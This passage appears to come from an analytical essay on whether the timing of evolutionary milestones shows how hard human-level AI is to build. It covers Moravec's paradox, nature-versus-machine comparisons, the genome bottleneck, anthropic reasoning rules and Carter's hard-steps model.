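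Evolution also has resources that engineers lack. It tests every design in the real world with no extra work, while engineers must build robots or spend computing power simulating an environment. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts the number of animals involved at "countless quadrillions" (*A critique of pure learning*, 2019). Living tissue assembles itself from food, heals, and copies itself. Selection can also improve a design without anyone understanding it, although engineers who train neural networks now have a version of this advantage. Bostrom and Sandberg caution that evolution has often done with primitive means what people cannot do with the latest technology.

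Evolution's constraints may have delayed abilities that engineers would find easy to build, but its resources may also have let it quickly produce abilities that engineers would find hard. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so the difference is innate. Changing the tunnels was apparently fairly easy for evolution once there was a mouse, but an engineer who wanted a robot to dig them would have no mouse to modify. Defenders can again reply that they mean the step after engineers have built the equivalent of the mouse, but then the second half of the transfer premise depends on the route premise.

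### Flight, wheels and other comparisons

| Ability | In nature | In machines |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | more than 300 million years ago | 1903 |
| Flight at under a gram | hundreds of millions of years ago | 2013, with power from a cable |
| Wheel on an axle | never in an animal | about 3500 BC |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | the last few thousand years, through teaching | 1600s with gears, 1940s with electronics |
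| Radio | never, as far as anyone knows | 1880s |
| Usable energy from sunlight | more than 2.4 billion years ago | 1954, with the first practical silicon cell |

Life existed for more than three billion years before any animal flew. The Wright brothers began their experiments in 1899 and flew four years later. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compared two animals and ten machines by multiplying mass by distance and dividing by the energy used. The wandering albatross scored about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule, the monarch butterfly 0.21, the first Wright Flyer 0.042 and a Boeing 747-400 0.61. The Flyer used about 50 times as much energy as an albatross to move the same mass the same distance, and the 747 uses between three and four times as much.

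In the same comparison, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S scores 111.7, about 50 times the albatross's score, but that figure cannot be right as a measure of flying efficiency. In level flight, the score equals the lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by the efficiency of the propulsion and divided by 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity. A score of 111.7 would need a lift-to-drag ratio of at least about 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70. The calculation probably leaves out most of the sunlight that powers the aircraft. It also leaves out the energy the albatross gets from the wind, so the bird's lead over the airliner may not mean much either.

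Evolution is far ahead of engineers at making very small fliers. By AI Impacts' figures, a monarch can travel about 350 kilometres on a kilojoule, roughly a quarter of a dietary calorie, while the Zephyr can travel 1.5 kilometres even on a generous estimate. Comparing distance alone favours light fliers, and a monarch weighs about half a gram. Bees carry their own fuel and find their way home. An 80-milligram robot that a Harvard group flew in 2013 got its power through a cable. In 2019 a 259-milligram version flew without a cable for less than a second, under lamps about three times as bright as the sun.

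Evolution and engineers also reached these abilities in opposite orders. Insects flew more than 100 million years before birds, but airliners were crossing oceans decades before anyone could make a gram-sized machine fly. If abilities that evolved earlier were easier to engineer, engineers should have built the small machine first.

The wheel looks like an even clearer exception, since people have made wheels for more than 5,000 years and no animal has one. Whether it counts as an exception depends on why animals lack wheels. In a 1983 paper, the anatomist Michael LaBarbera called this question part of the "professional folklore" of biology (Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don’t Animals Have Wheels?*, 2013, reproduces the opening). According to McCourt's *Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?* (1988), LaBarbera's answer is that natural ground is nothing like a road. The palaeontologist Stephen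 Jay Gould thought the obstacle was anatomical, because a living part needs physical connections to the rest of the body and a freely spinning wheel would twist them. An essay in Science Musings (1993) argues that Gould was too pessimistic, since machines already pass electricity and lubricants across rotating joints and nature could in principle do something similar.

If Gould is right, wheels were extremely hard for evolution and easy for people, which is bad for the transfer premise. If LaBarbera is right, wheels would have been little use to most animals, and their absence isn't evidence of difficulty. (Bacteria do spin a corkscrew-shaped tail with a rotary motor, but they are small enough to manage without blood vessels.)

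Radio is ambiguous in a similar way. The biologist Matthew Cobb asked physicists why no organism detects it (Cobb (2013), in *Why don’t any organisms detect radio waves?*). They told him that radio waves carry too little energy to shift electrons in molecules, as light does in eyes and leaves, and that little natural radio reaches the ground. The huge dish of the Lovell telescope collects about a hundred-thousandth of a joule a year from one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. Radio communication would also have had trouble getting started, because an animal would gain almost nothing from detecting radio until others transmitted it, and nothing from transmitting until others could detect it. Engineers avoid this problem because they can build the transmitter and the receiver together.

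Scientists have not entirely settled whether organisms can sense radio waves. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Can Organisms Sense via Radio Frequency?* describes a project to look for organisms that do, and one of its researchers said a positive result would be a scientific first.

Arithmetic appears to fit the argument from evolutionary time better, because it is recent and was easy to automate, but it is a cultural invention rather than an evolved ability. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers by the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. Natural selection never produced a ten-digit multiplier, however. People learn the method from other people and carry it out slowly with a brain that evolved for other things, so the date of its invention doesn't show how hard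 it would have been to evolve.

Photosynthesis is ancient and matters more to a plant's survival than almost anything else, yet engineers surpassed it on one measure fairly quickly. Commercial solar panels convert more than 20% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, while most crops store 1% or 2% as plant matter. But electricity and plant matter are different products, and panels have to be made in a factory. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, while the fastest-growing duckweeds can double their mass in under two days in a pond without human help.

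These six cases are hand-picked, and a different six might favour evolution more. They still show that difficulty for evolution doesn't reliably predict difficulty for engineers, and that the answer can depend on what is measured. Engineers have done best where they could use materials or energy that living things could not, and worst where a machine must be tiny, carry its own fuel, or build and repair itself.

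### The genome bottleneck

The need to fit a design into a genome affects which part of AI research we should compare with evolution. The human genome contains about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure is 400 megabytes, about what one bit per base pair would give, and Zador rounds up to a gigabyte. The difference hardly matters, because describing the brain would take far more information than any of these figures.

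A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Zador calculates how much information it would take to list them. Picking one target from 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, without recording the strength of each connection. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of the DNA described the brain. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), a later paper from Zador's group, estimates that the genome falls short by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000 for the human cortex. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the same method gives a list of about 7 kilobytes, which fits easily in its genome.

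The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore contain rules for growing the brain instead of a list of its connections. A rule can be very short. Zador gives the example of connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which would wire up a grid of any size.

The genome has no room for the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. This bottleneck counts against the common comparison between evolution and the training of an artificial neural network, in which a program adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network performs well. Erdil concludes that evolution is more like designing a network and deciding how to train it, and that the training takes place during an animal's life. He estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, or between 10²³ and 10²⁵ by the age of 30. The largest training runs of 2026, at the 2 × 10²⁶ operations estimated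 earlier, would use between 20 and 2,000 times as many. If Erdil is right, engineers already have more computation than a brain uses in its first 30 years, and any remaining advantage of the brain must lie mostly in its learning methods, which evolution produced.

Zador accepts the bottleneck but emphasises how much animals can do before they have learned anything. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He describes two nested processes, an outer one in which evolution shapes the wiring rules over generations, and an inner one in which each animal learns. An artificial network usually begins with much less built in, so on his account its training has to supply some of what evolution provides to an animal, as well as what the animal learns in its lifetime. It is therefore less surprising that a network needs more data than a child does, and the data from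 a single lifetime may be too low a standard for comparison.

On both accounts, evolution produced a set of rules, and the size of the genome roughly limits how long those rules can be, leaving aside what the egg cell and the environment contribute. Much of the genome has nothing to do with brains, and Erdil notes that people share a significant portion of it with plants. This is somewhat encouraging for engineers, but a short design can still take a very long search to find, just as a safe's combination can be hard to guess even if it is only ten digits long.

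Evolution also did not have to keep our genome so small. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, although even that is too small to list a human brain's connections. Zador suspects that the limit on genome size is useful, because it favours general rules that work in new situations.

An ability that was hard for evolution to produce also need not be hard to engineer because engineers can copy evolution's designs once biologists have found them. The convolutional networks that transformed computer vision were partly inspired by how neurons in the visual cortex each respond to a small region of the scene. Evolution may have needed a long search to find that arrangement, but the engineers who borrowed it did not have to repeat the search.

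### Old and strongly selected abilities

Moravec used evolutionary age to explain why machines struggle to see and move as well as people. Erdil thinks age alone is not enough. In his view, an ability is hard for machines to match when it is old enough for selection to have refined it, and when selection was strong because doing it better made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. The general reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new to meet the first.

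Erdil gives basic communication as a counterexample to relying on age alone. It is very old, yet computers can exchange far more information per second than people can. He attributes this to weak selection, because an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly.

Electric fish suggest that explanations based on self-interest are incomplete. Some African species signal to each other with electric pulses, and WashU's *Jump in communication skills led to species explosion among electric fishes* (2011) describes them as having evolved extreme sensitivity to small differences in the pulses' timing. Selection on communication seems to have been strong in these fish, but any cheap radio can carry more information. The fish's signals weaken with distance like the field around a battery in water, and are not radio waves. Animals may communicate less well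 than computers partly because they never evolved radio or cables, however strong the selection.

Erdil's account concerns how well people and animals perform a task, not how hard the task is to do at all. The Wright Flyer flew, but it used 50 times as much energy as an albatross for the same work. By contrast, people are so bad at multiplication that even early computers could beat them. When someone calls vision harder than chess, they may mean that seeing is difficult for any machine, or that people see so well that a machine must be excellent to match them. Long refinement by selection is evidence only that human or animal performance is hard to match, which is what Moravec had in mind when he called people "prodigious Olympians in perceptual and motor areas".

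A warehouse robot can be useful without seeing as well as a cat, so engineers who want a product may not need to meet such a high standard. The standard matters more for the argument from evolutionary time, because animal-level AI and human-level AI are both defined by matching a living creature. But a machine might meet a low standard for reasoning without first having animal abilities.

Erdil also proposes a way to estimate, without using dates, how much selection has refined a task. Strong selection removes poor variants, so people should differ little at the tasks it has refined. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He suggests comparing the typical person with the best, after equal training, and treating a small gap as a sign of heavy refinement. He also thinks this explains why Moravec's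 paradox surprises people, who tend to assume that a task is easy if everyone does it about equally well. He admits that the measure doesn't always work. It seems to fail for reading printed letters, because literate adults hardly differ at it and writing is too recent for selection to have refined the skill.

The account assumes that there were better designs for evolution to find. If there were not, the extra time would have added nothing. Erdil acknowledges this, and takes the weak performance of AI systems on some tasks as a sign that long refinement does lead to much better designs, but says it is "not decisive evidence". Using this as evidence is also nearly circular, because the account is meant to explain why AI systems are weak at old tasks.

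Opinions differ on how close evolution has come to the best designs. According to a comment quoted in the LessWrong question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, eyes work at the limits set by optics and quantum physics, and the brain is probably near the best possible trade-off between its costs and abilities. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is much less efficient than that. Even a perfect eye wouldn't settle whether Erdil's assumption is right, because it could have become perfect in ten million years or in 500 million. Nilsson and Pelger's calculation suggests that the optics, at least, could have evolved quickly.

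Zador offers some of the independent support that the transfer premise needs. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than a bird and carries more cargo, but it cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. He thinks the work people want from an intelligent machine is more like the bird's. In his view, that work is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine with a brain-like structure could do it. Engineers would then have to solve many of the problems evolution solved, whatever materials they used. Zador also accepts the conclusion of the argument from evolutionary time, and suggests that human intelligence may be only a small step beyond a mouse's.

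In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models now converse fluently, and their design takes little from brain anatomy beyond the general idea of connected neurons. Zador could reply that requiring the full range of human abilities is still a much tighter specification than requiring conversation. But language was one of his main examples of what machines lacked, and engineers achieved it without first building a machine with a mouse's abilities.

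## How our own existence biases the record

The timing and transfer premises both assume that the history of life on Earth is a fair sample of what evolution does. But we are a product of that history, so we were bound to find that it produced people. We would find this even if life on a million other Earth-like planets had never got past bacteria, because no one would have evolved on those planets to study it.

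This bias is an observation selection effect, which arises because only worlds that produced observers can be studied from within. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) compares such effects to a telephone poll, which misses the opinions of people without telephones.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a Hard Intelligence scenario, in which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level minds, and a Non-hard Intelligence scenario, in which most living planets do. Under either scenario, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, so the bias could hide even extreme difficulty. *Observer selection effects* lists some of the luck that our species may have needed, including a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and a chemical coincidence that produced cells. Every other intelligent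 species would have had its own run of luck, so ours does not tell us whether intelligence is common.

Our existence does rule out some combinations of hypotheses. Neal puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10²². Even if every star had a planet with life, Hard Intelligence would imply an expected 10⁻⁹⁷⁸ civilisations, which is effectively none. Hard Intelligence is therefore believable only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. A milder version needs no such assumption. If one living planet in 10¹⁵ produced a civilisation, those 10²² stars would still have ten million civilisations, and each would look back on a history in which evolution had succeeded in producing intelligence.

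### Ten rooms or a thousand

Whether our existence favours one scenario over the other depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Everyone he creates is told these rules. Suppose you are one of these people and you learn that your room number is from 1 to 10. How probable is heads?

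The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, which here can be everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone is in a room either way. Seeing that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes heads more likely, because this was certain on heads but had a chance of only 10 in 1,000, or 1/100, on tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99%.

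The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Shulman and Bostrom use it together with SSA. In the coin-toss example, tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so tails is 100 times as likely before you see your room number. Seeing a room number from 1 to 10 then favours heads by a factor of 100, which makes the odds even again. Under SSA alone, the odds are even before you see the number, and heads is almost certain afterwards.

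### From rooms to planets

Suppose a follower of SSA takes the reference class to be all evolved intelligent beings. In both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, every member of that class belongs to a species that evolved intelligence, so belonging to one is no evidence for either scenario. Someone who started with even odds would keep them, and would need details of biology to decide between the scenarios.

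Under SIA, the matter is settled before we consider any evolutionary evidence. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence does, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than its rival. Even then, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, calls this "almost an a priori argument".

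SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what we see: an old planet in an apparently empty galaxy. These are not the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find that theirs had taken more than four billion years. If civilisations were very common, one of them might have settled Earth before people evolved. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this tension as an SIA version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there ought to be many, and argues that SIA's defenders need some mechanism that suppresses observers. Shulman and Bostrom mention candidates such as interstellar travel being practically impossible. They conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as Hard Intelligence implies.

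### What each rule costs

The usual objection to SIA is that it makes people far too confident. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, imagine two physical theories that fit the evidence equally well and agree about the size of the universe, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to test them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely, and bets ten thousand dollars on it against their one thousand. The experiment favours the other theory. Such experiments mislead one time in a million, so the philosopher still thinks the theory with more observers is a million times more likely and accepts the same bet again.

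Bostrom and Ćirković think this comes close to refuting SIA. Their case closely resembles the question about evolution, since Hard and Non-hard Intelligence also differ on how densely observers occur, though by a factor much larger than a trillion. SIA also has the awkward consequence that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

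*Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) defends SIA. It argues that the case of the philosopher is unconvincing, and that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. The doomsday argument applies SSA to a person's place in the sequence of all humans. Roughly 70 billion people came before us. That would be less surprising if there will be 200 billion people in all than if there will be 200 trillion, so SSA makes an early end for humanity more likely than it would otherwise seem.

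SSA's own weak point is the reference class. Neal objects that choosing a class expresses no belief about what the world is like, and so should not change our beliefs about the world. For the evolution of intelligence, the choice can change SSA's conclusion. Suppose that every planet with life has animals, and that the class includes all of them. Members of a civilisation are then about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times rarer within the class under Hard Intelligence than under Non-hard Intelligence, so finding yourself in a civilisation is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, as it is under SIA. SSA left the question open before only because the class excluded animals such as squirrels. It seems reasonable to exclude squirrels, since they do not wonder how they evolved, but a follower of SSA then needs a principle for where to draw the line. Neal raises the same problem when he asks how intelligent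 imaginary beings on Jupiter would have to be to count.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal drops both rules. In his full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), your evidence is everything you remember, including details as irrelevant as the name of your kindergarten teacher. You weigh each hypothesis by how probable it makes the existence of someone with exactly those memories, ignoring the further fact that this someone is you. If each person in the coin toss has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the chance that someone has them is about 10ε on heads and 1,000ε on tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. This is the same answer SIA gives, and FNC requires no reference class.

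FNC therefore faces the objection about the overconfident philosopher too. Neal replies to it, for theories that differ in how densely observers occur, by imagining that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever happens on its planets. When the beings in our Sun discover us, they will reasonably take it as evidence that planets often produce civilisations. They have the same information as we do, so we ought to agree with them. Followers of SSA can also reach agreement with the star-beings, but only by putting both groups in one reference class. The star-beings must then start with a bias towards theories on which planets are mostly empty, because they are not from a planet. Neal finds this reasoning no less presumptuous than the philosopher's.

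He also shows why FNC does not favour ever more crowded galaxies. Let *p* be the chance that evolution on Earth, left alone, produces someone with your memories. Whatever makes *p* larger also makes other intelligent species more common, and one of them might have colonised Earth or made itself known. If the expected number of such interfering species is *cp*, the chance that you exist with your present memories is *p* × e^(−*cp*). This is greatest when *cp* = 1, so FNC most favours the value of *p* at which about one other species would be expected to interfere. That still counts heavily against Hard Intelligence, at least in a finite universe. In an infinite one, someone with your memories would exist under either scenario, so this simple form of FNC could not distinguish between them.

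*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) adds back the fact that Neal leaves out. Its full indexical conditioning (FIC) multiplies the probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from everyone who exists would pick that person. In the coin toss, before you see your room number, the results for heads (10ε × 1/10) and tails (1,000ε × 1/1,000) are equal, as under SSA.

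| Rule | Probability of heads before you see your room number | Probability of heads once you know it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| FNC | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| FIC | 1/2 | 100/101 |

When FIC is applied to planets, our existence is weak evidence about how likely a suitable planet is to produce observers. Let *q* be that likelihood and *N* the number of suitable planets. The weight FIC gives each value of *q* is proportional to 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, the chance that at least one planet produces observers. With a million planets, this chance is almost exactly 1 whether *q* is one in ten or one in 100,000, and it falls to about 0.01 when *q* is one in 100 million. Our existence therefore suggests that *q* is probably not far below 1/*N*, but it provides little other information about *q*.

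Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class makes no difference, provided the class is large enough for the question. Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. Her birth there is slight evidence that a large proportion of people are Welsh. Widening the class from the United Kingdom to the world only adds a second unknown, the proportion of the world's people who are British, and her birth is evidence about that too.

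This works well for countries, but it may not answer the question for the step from animals to people. A class large enough for that question would seem to include animals. The unknown proportion is then the share of animals that are intelligent observers, and by Alice's reasoning our own case is evidence that this share is large. Brewer and colleagues avoid this result by using a class of conscious observers, which they deliberately leave vague. Someone who thinks mice are conscious might apply the same method and reach a different conclusion.

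### An early start for life

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, but our own existence may weaken this as evidence that life starts easily. If evolution usually needs about four billion years to get from the first cells to astronomers, and a planet stays habitable for only five or six billion, then astronomers will nearly always find that life on their planet began early, even if life rarely begins at all.

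In Brewer and colleagues' model, life has a constant chance λ of starting per billion years on each of *N* planets, during a window of *T* billion years. It started here after *t* billion years. The weight for each value of λ is proportional to

(1 − e^(−*N*λ*T*)) × λe^(−λ*t*) / (1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

The first factor is the chance that life arises anywhere, and it rules out only the very lowest rates. The rest measures how well λ predicts an early start, given that life began on this planet within the window. As λ gets smaller, that part levels off at 1/*T* instead of falling to zero, because a very rare event that happens in the window is as likely to happen early as late. With *t* = 0.5 and *T* = 10, the best-fitting rate is about two per billion years, which predicts the early start only seven times better than an extremely low rate does. A factor of seven makes little difference to someone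 whose initial uncertainty about λ spans dozens of powers of ten. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic views about how common life is.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, sounds more optimistic. His model also allows for the time intelligence takes to evolve. When life appears early enough, the odds in favour of a fast origin over a slow one are at least *T*/2*t*. Fossils 3.7 billion years old give odds of less than 4 to 1. A recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago reduces *t* to about 0.2. With *T* at 5.3, the odds rise to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Kipping cautions that the new date may not hold up and that Earth's conditions could be very rare. His result is compatible with Brewer and colleagues'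 conclusion, since someone who initially thought a fast origin 100 times less likely than a slow one would still think it about eight times less likely.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) denies that there is a bias to correct. It argues that we should judge the probabilities as they stood before life began, when Earth was a typical lifeless planet, and on that basis it finds strong to decisive evidence for a rapid origin. This reasoning would be right if someone had picked Earth at random before life began and then waited to see what happened, but we picked it afterwards, because we live here.

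### Facts that escape the bias

Some abilities were not necessary for our existence, and their presence on Earth is much better evidence of how common they are. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find prey by sound, and which no human ancestor needed. If you initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us, then finding it on Earth should raise your probability for 100% from 1/2 to 100/101, because the finding is 100 times as likely if every such planet has it.

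The calculation resembles the one for the coin toss, but here all four rules agree. Both hypotheses predict the same number of observers and differ only in how many of them share a planet with an echolocating animal. SIA and FNC therefore favor neither hypothesis for having a larger population, and SSA and FIC give the same answer for any reference class that includes all these observers. For abilities like echolocation, we don't need to settle which rule is correct.

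Evidence from a single planet counts heavily against the hypothesis that echolocation is extremely rare, but it does less to show whether echolocation evolves on half of all planets or on all of them. If those two hypotheses started at even odds, the evidence would move the odds only to 2 to 1 in favor of all planets. The calculation also assumes that you had echolocation in mind before you looked. If thousands of abilities each evolve on 1% of planets, any planet will have dozens of them, and someone who picks one from those that did evolve will learn little about how rare it is.

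Abilities that evolved more than once escape the bias for a similar reason. A species that needed eyes to become intelligent will certainly find eyes among its ancestors, but it won't necessarily find that other lineages evolved them separately. When separate lineages do evolve the same ability, which biologists call convergent evolution, this is evidence that the ability was not absurdly hard to evolve from what their common ancestor already had. It doesn't show how hard those earlier steps were. All animal eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the last common ancestor of animals with eyes already had, so the number of times eyes evolved does not show whether opsins arose by an unlikely accident. The same limit applies to the intelligence of crows and octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us already had a nervous system.

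The bias is strongest for steps that our ancestors needed and that, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom list the origin of life, the first complex cells, nervous systems and humans themselves among the things that might have taken extraordinary luck. The fact that no other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence is also hard to interpret, because the first species to get there may take over the way of life that a second would have needed. People did this when they drove all their closest relatives to extinction. If this is typical, most civilisations would be alone on their planets even if the last step to human-level intelligence was easy.

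### What this does to the timing premise

If observers could not have evolved without an ability, we cannot infer from its presence alone whether it evolved easily or through great luck. The date it appeared may provide some evidence, but an extremely lucky step can have the same kind of date as an easy one. This bias matters much less when comparing abilities that observers did not need. To judge whether echolocation was harder to evolve than bird flight, we would have to consider starting points, population sizes and how strongly selection favoured each, but could largely ignore our own existence.

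The argument from evolutionary time compares perception and movement with human reasoning, and our ancestors needed all three. For perception and movement, other lineages provide a partial check, because insects, octopuses and vertebrates developed complex eyes and skilled movement independently. Human-level reasoning evolved only once on Earth. The claim that its last stage was easy therefore rests on a single interval of six million years, in a lineage that had to develop such reasoning for anyone to be able to measure the interval.

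## Hard steps and what short intervals can show

A species that could not exist without some evolutionary step can still learn something from when the step happened. How much it can learn depends on a model of evolution that Brandon Carter published in 1983. Later writers have used it to argue that intelligent life is rare and to limit how much luck could have been involved in the evolution from apes to people.

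### Carter's coincidence

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) compared the time evolution on Earth took to produce a scientific civilisation (about 4 billion years) with the time the Sun can burn steadily (about 10 billion years). These times have no obvious connection, because evolution is slow for biological reasons and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. One could easily have been millions of times longer than the other, yet they agree to within a factor of about two.

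To explain this, Carter considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilisation on a planet that stayed habitable for ever. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, civilisation should have appeared while the Sun was young, and it did not. If the average were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the match would be a strange coincidence. If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time. On the few where civilisation appeared, evolution would have been unusually fast, but there is no reason to expect it to have been faster than necessary. Evolution would therefore usually have taken up a good part of the star's life, as it has here. Carter concluded that the average is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and that civilisations are very rare.

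The argument makes the controversial assumption that nothing in Earth's environment held evolution back. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) mentions a rival account, based on Earth's geological history, in which evolution needed no improbable steps.

Carter thought natural selection could work quickly. He calculated that a reproductive advantage of about 1% could produce major changes in a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years even in a species that breeds as slowly as ours. If selection had strongly and steadily favoured steps towards civilisation from the start, the process could have been tens of thousands of times faster. He therefore supposed that lineages spend most of their time hardly changing, or changing in no particular direction, until circumstances happen to favour a step towards intelligence.

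In Carter's model, each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, and some steps are quick. He expected eyes to take much less time to evolve than the Earth has existed, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. Wings seemed harder to him, because few lineages have evolved them and a half-formed wing is usually a burden. Unlike Brooks, Carter judged difficulty by whether an organ's early stages would be useful, not by how long the organ took to appear.

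A step is hard if its average wait is longer than the planet's habitable window, the time for which the planet can support the life in question. Only hard steps affect the odds that the planet will produce a civilisation in time. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates the definition with dice. Rolling two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy for someone with hundreds of throws and hard for someone with only a dozen.

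### Five locks in one hour

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) shows the effect of hard steps on the timing of a successful history. In its example, a person has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Each extra dial makes a lock ten times harder, so the average times to open them range from 0.01 hours to 100 hours. Only about one attempt in 10,000 opens all five locks within the hour. The table gives Hanson's averages for the successful attempts.

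| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easiest locks take nearly their usual times, but the two hardest take equal times, although one is ten times harder than the other. Someone who saw only the record of a successful attempt could identify the easy locks but could not tell the ten-hour lock from the hundred-hour one. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

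ak1089, in *Five Locks*, simulated a similar puzzle with a limit of half an hour. Of 200 million attempts, 162,767 succeeded. In these, the fourth lock took 457 seconds on average and the fifth took 460, although the fifth was ten times harder.

The example also shows why we need to allow for the bias from our own existence. Someone who hears only about successes, and doesn't allow for that, will conclude that a hundred-hour lock usually opens in a quarter of an hour. Whitmire denies that we need to allow for this bias, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026).

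### Why the hard steps take equal times

The result can be derived using only school mathematics. Suppose someone must open two hard locks, A and then B, within 60 minutes. Let *a* be the chance of opening lock A in any given minute spent working on it, and *b* the same chance for lock B. Both chances are tiny.

The chance that A opens in minute 10 and B in minute 30 is very nearly *a* × *b*, since hard locks are unlikely to have opened sooner. The same is true for every other pair of minutes, such as 29 and 31. There are 1,770 such pairs, so the chance of success is about 1,770*ab*, and each pair accounts for 1/1,770 of the successes, whatever *a* and *b* are. Making lock B a thousand times harder therefore makes success a thousand times rarer, but among the successes, the opening times are distributed as before.

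A successful hour has three parts: the wait for A, the wait for B and the time left over. Every way of dividing the hour into these parts is equally likely, and swapping the lengths of two parts gives another equally likely division. All three therefore have the same average length, which is 20 minutes.

The same reasoning works for any number of hard steps. If *n* of them must happen in order within a window of length *T*, a history in which they all happen has *n* waits plus the time left after the last step. Each of these *n* + 1 parts averages *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard the steps are. Earth's habitable window for complex life is about 5.2 billion years, from the early oceans until roughly a billion years from now, when the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot. With four hard steps, each part would average 5.2/5 = 1.04 billion years.

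These are only averages. A random division usually has some long parts and some short ones, and Hanson notes that the spread of each duration is at least 76% of its mean. Which hard steps had long waits and which had short ones is pure chance, so the timing premise fails completely as a way to tell which of them was harder. Timing can still help distinguish easy steps from hard ones, because a wait that is very short compared with the window probably belongs to an easy step.

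### How many hard steps?

The time left over is on average as long as each wait, so it gives a rough estimate of how many hard steps there were. In 1983, Carter thought Earth had about another 5 billion years, half of the total, which suggested only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Climate models later put the remaining time at about a billion years, so in 2007 he raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of perhaps six.

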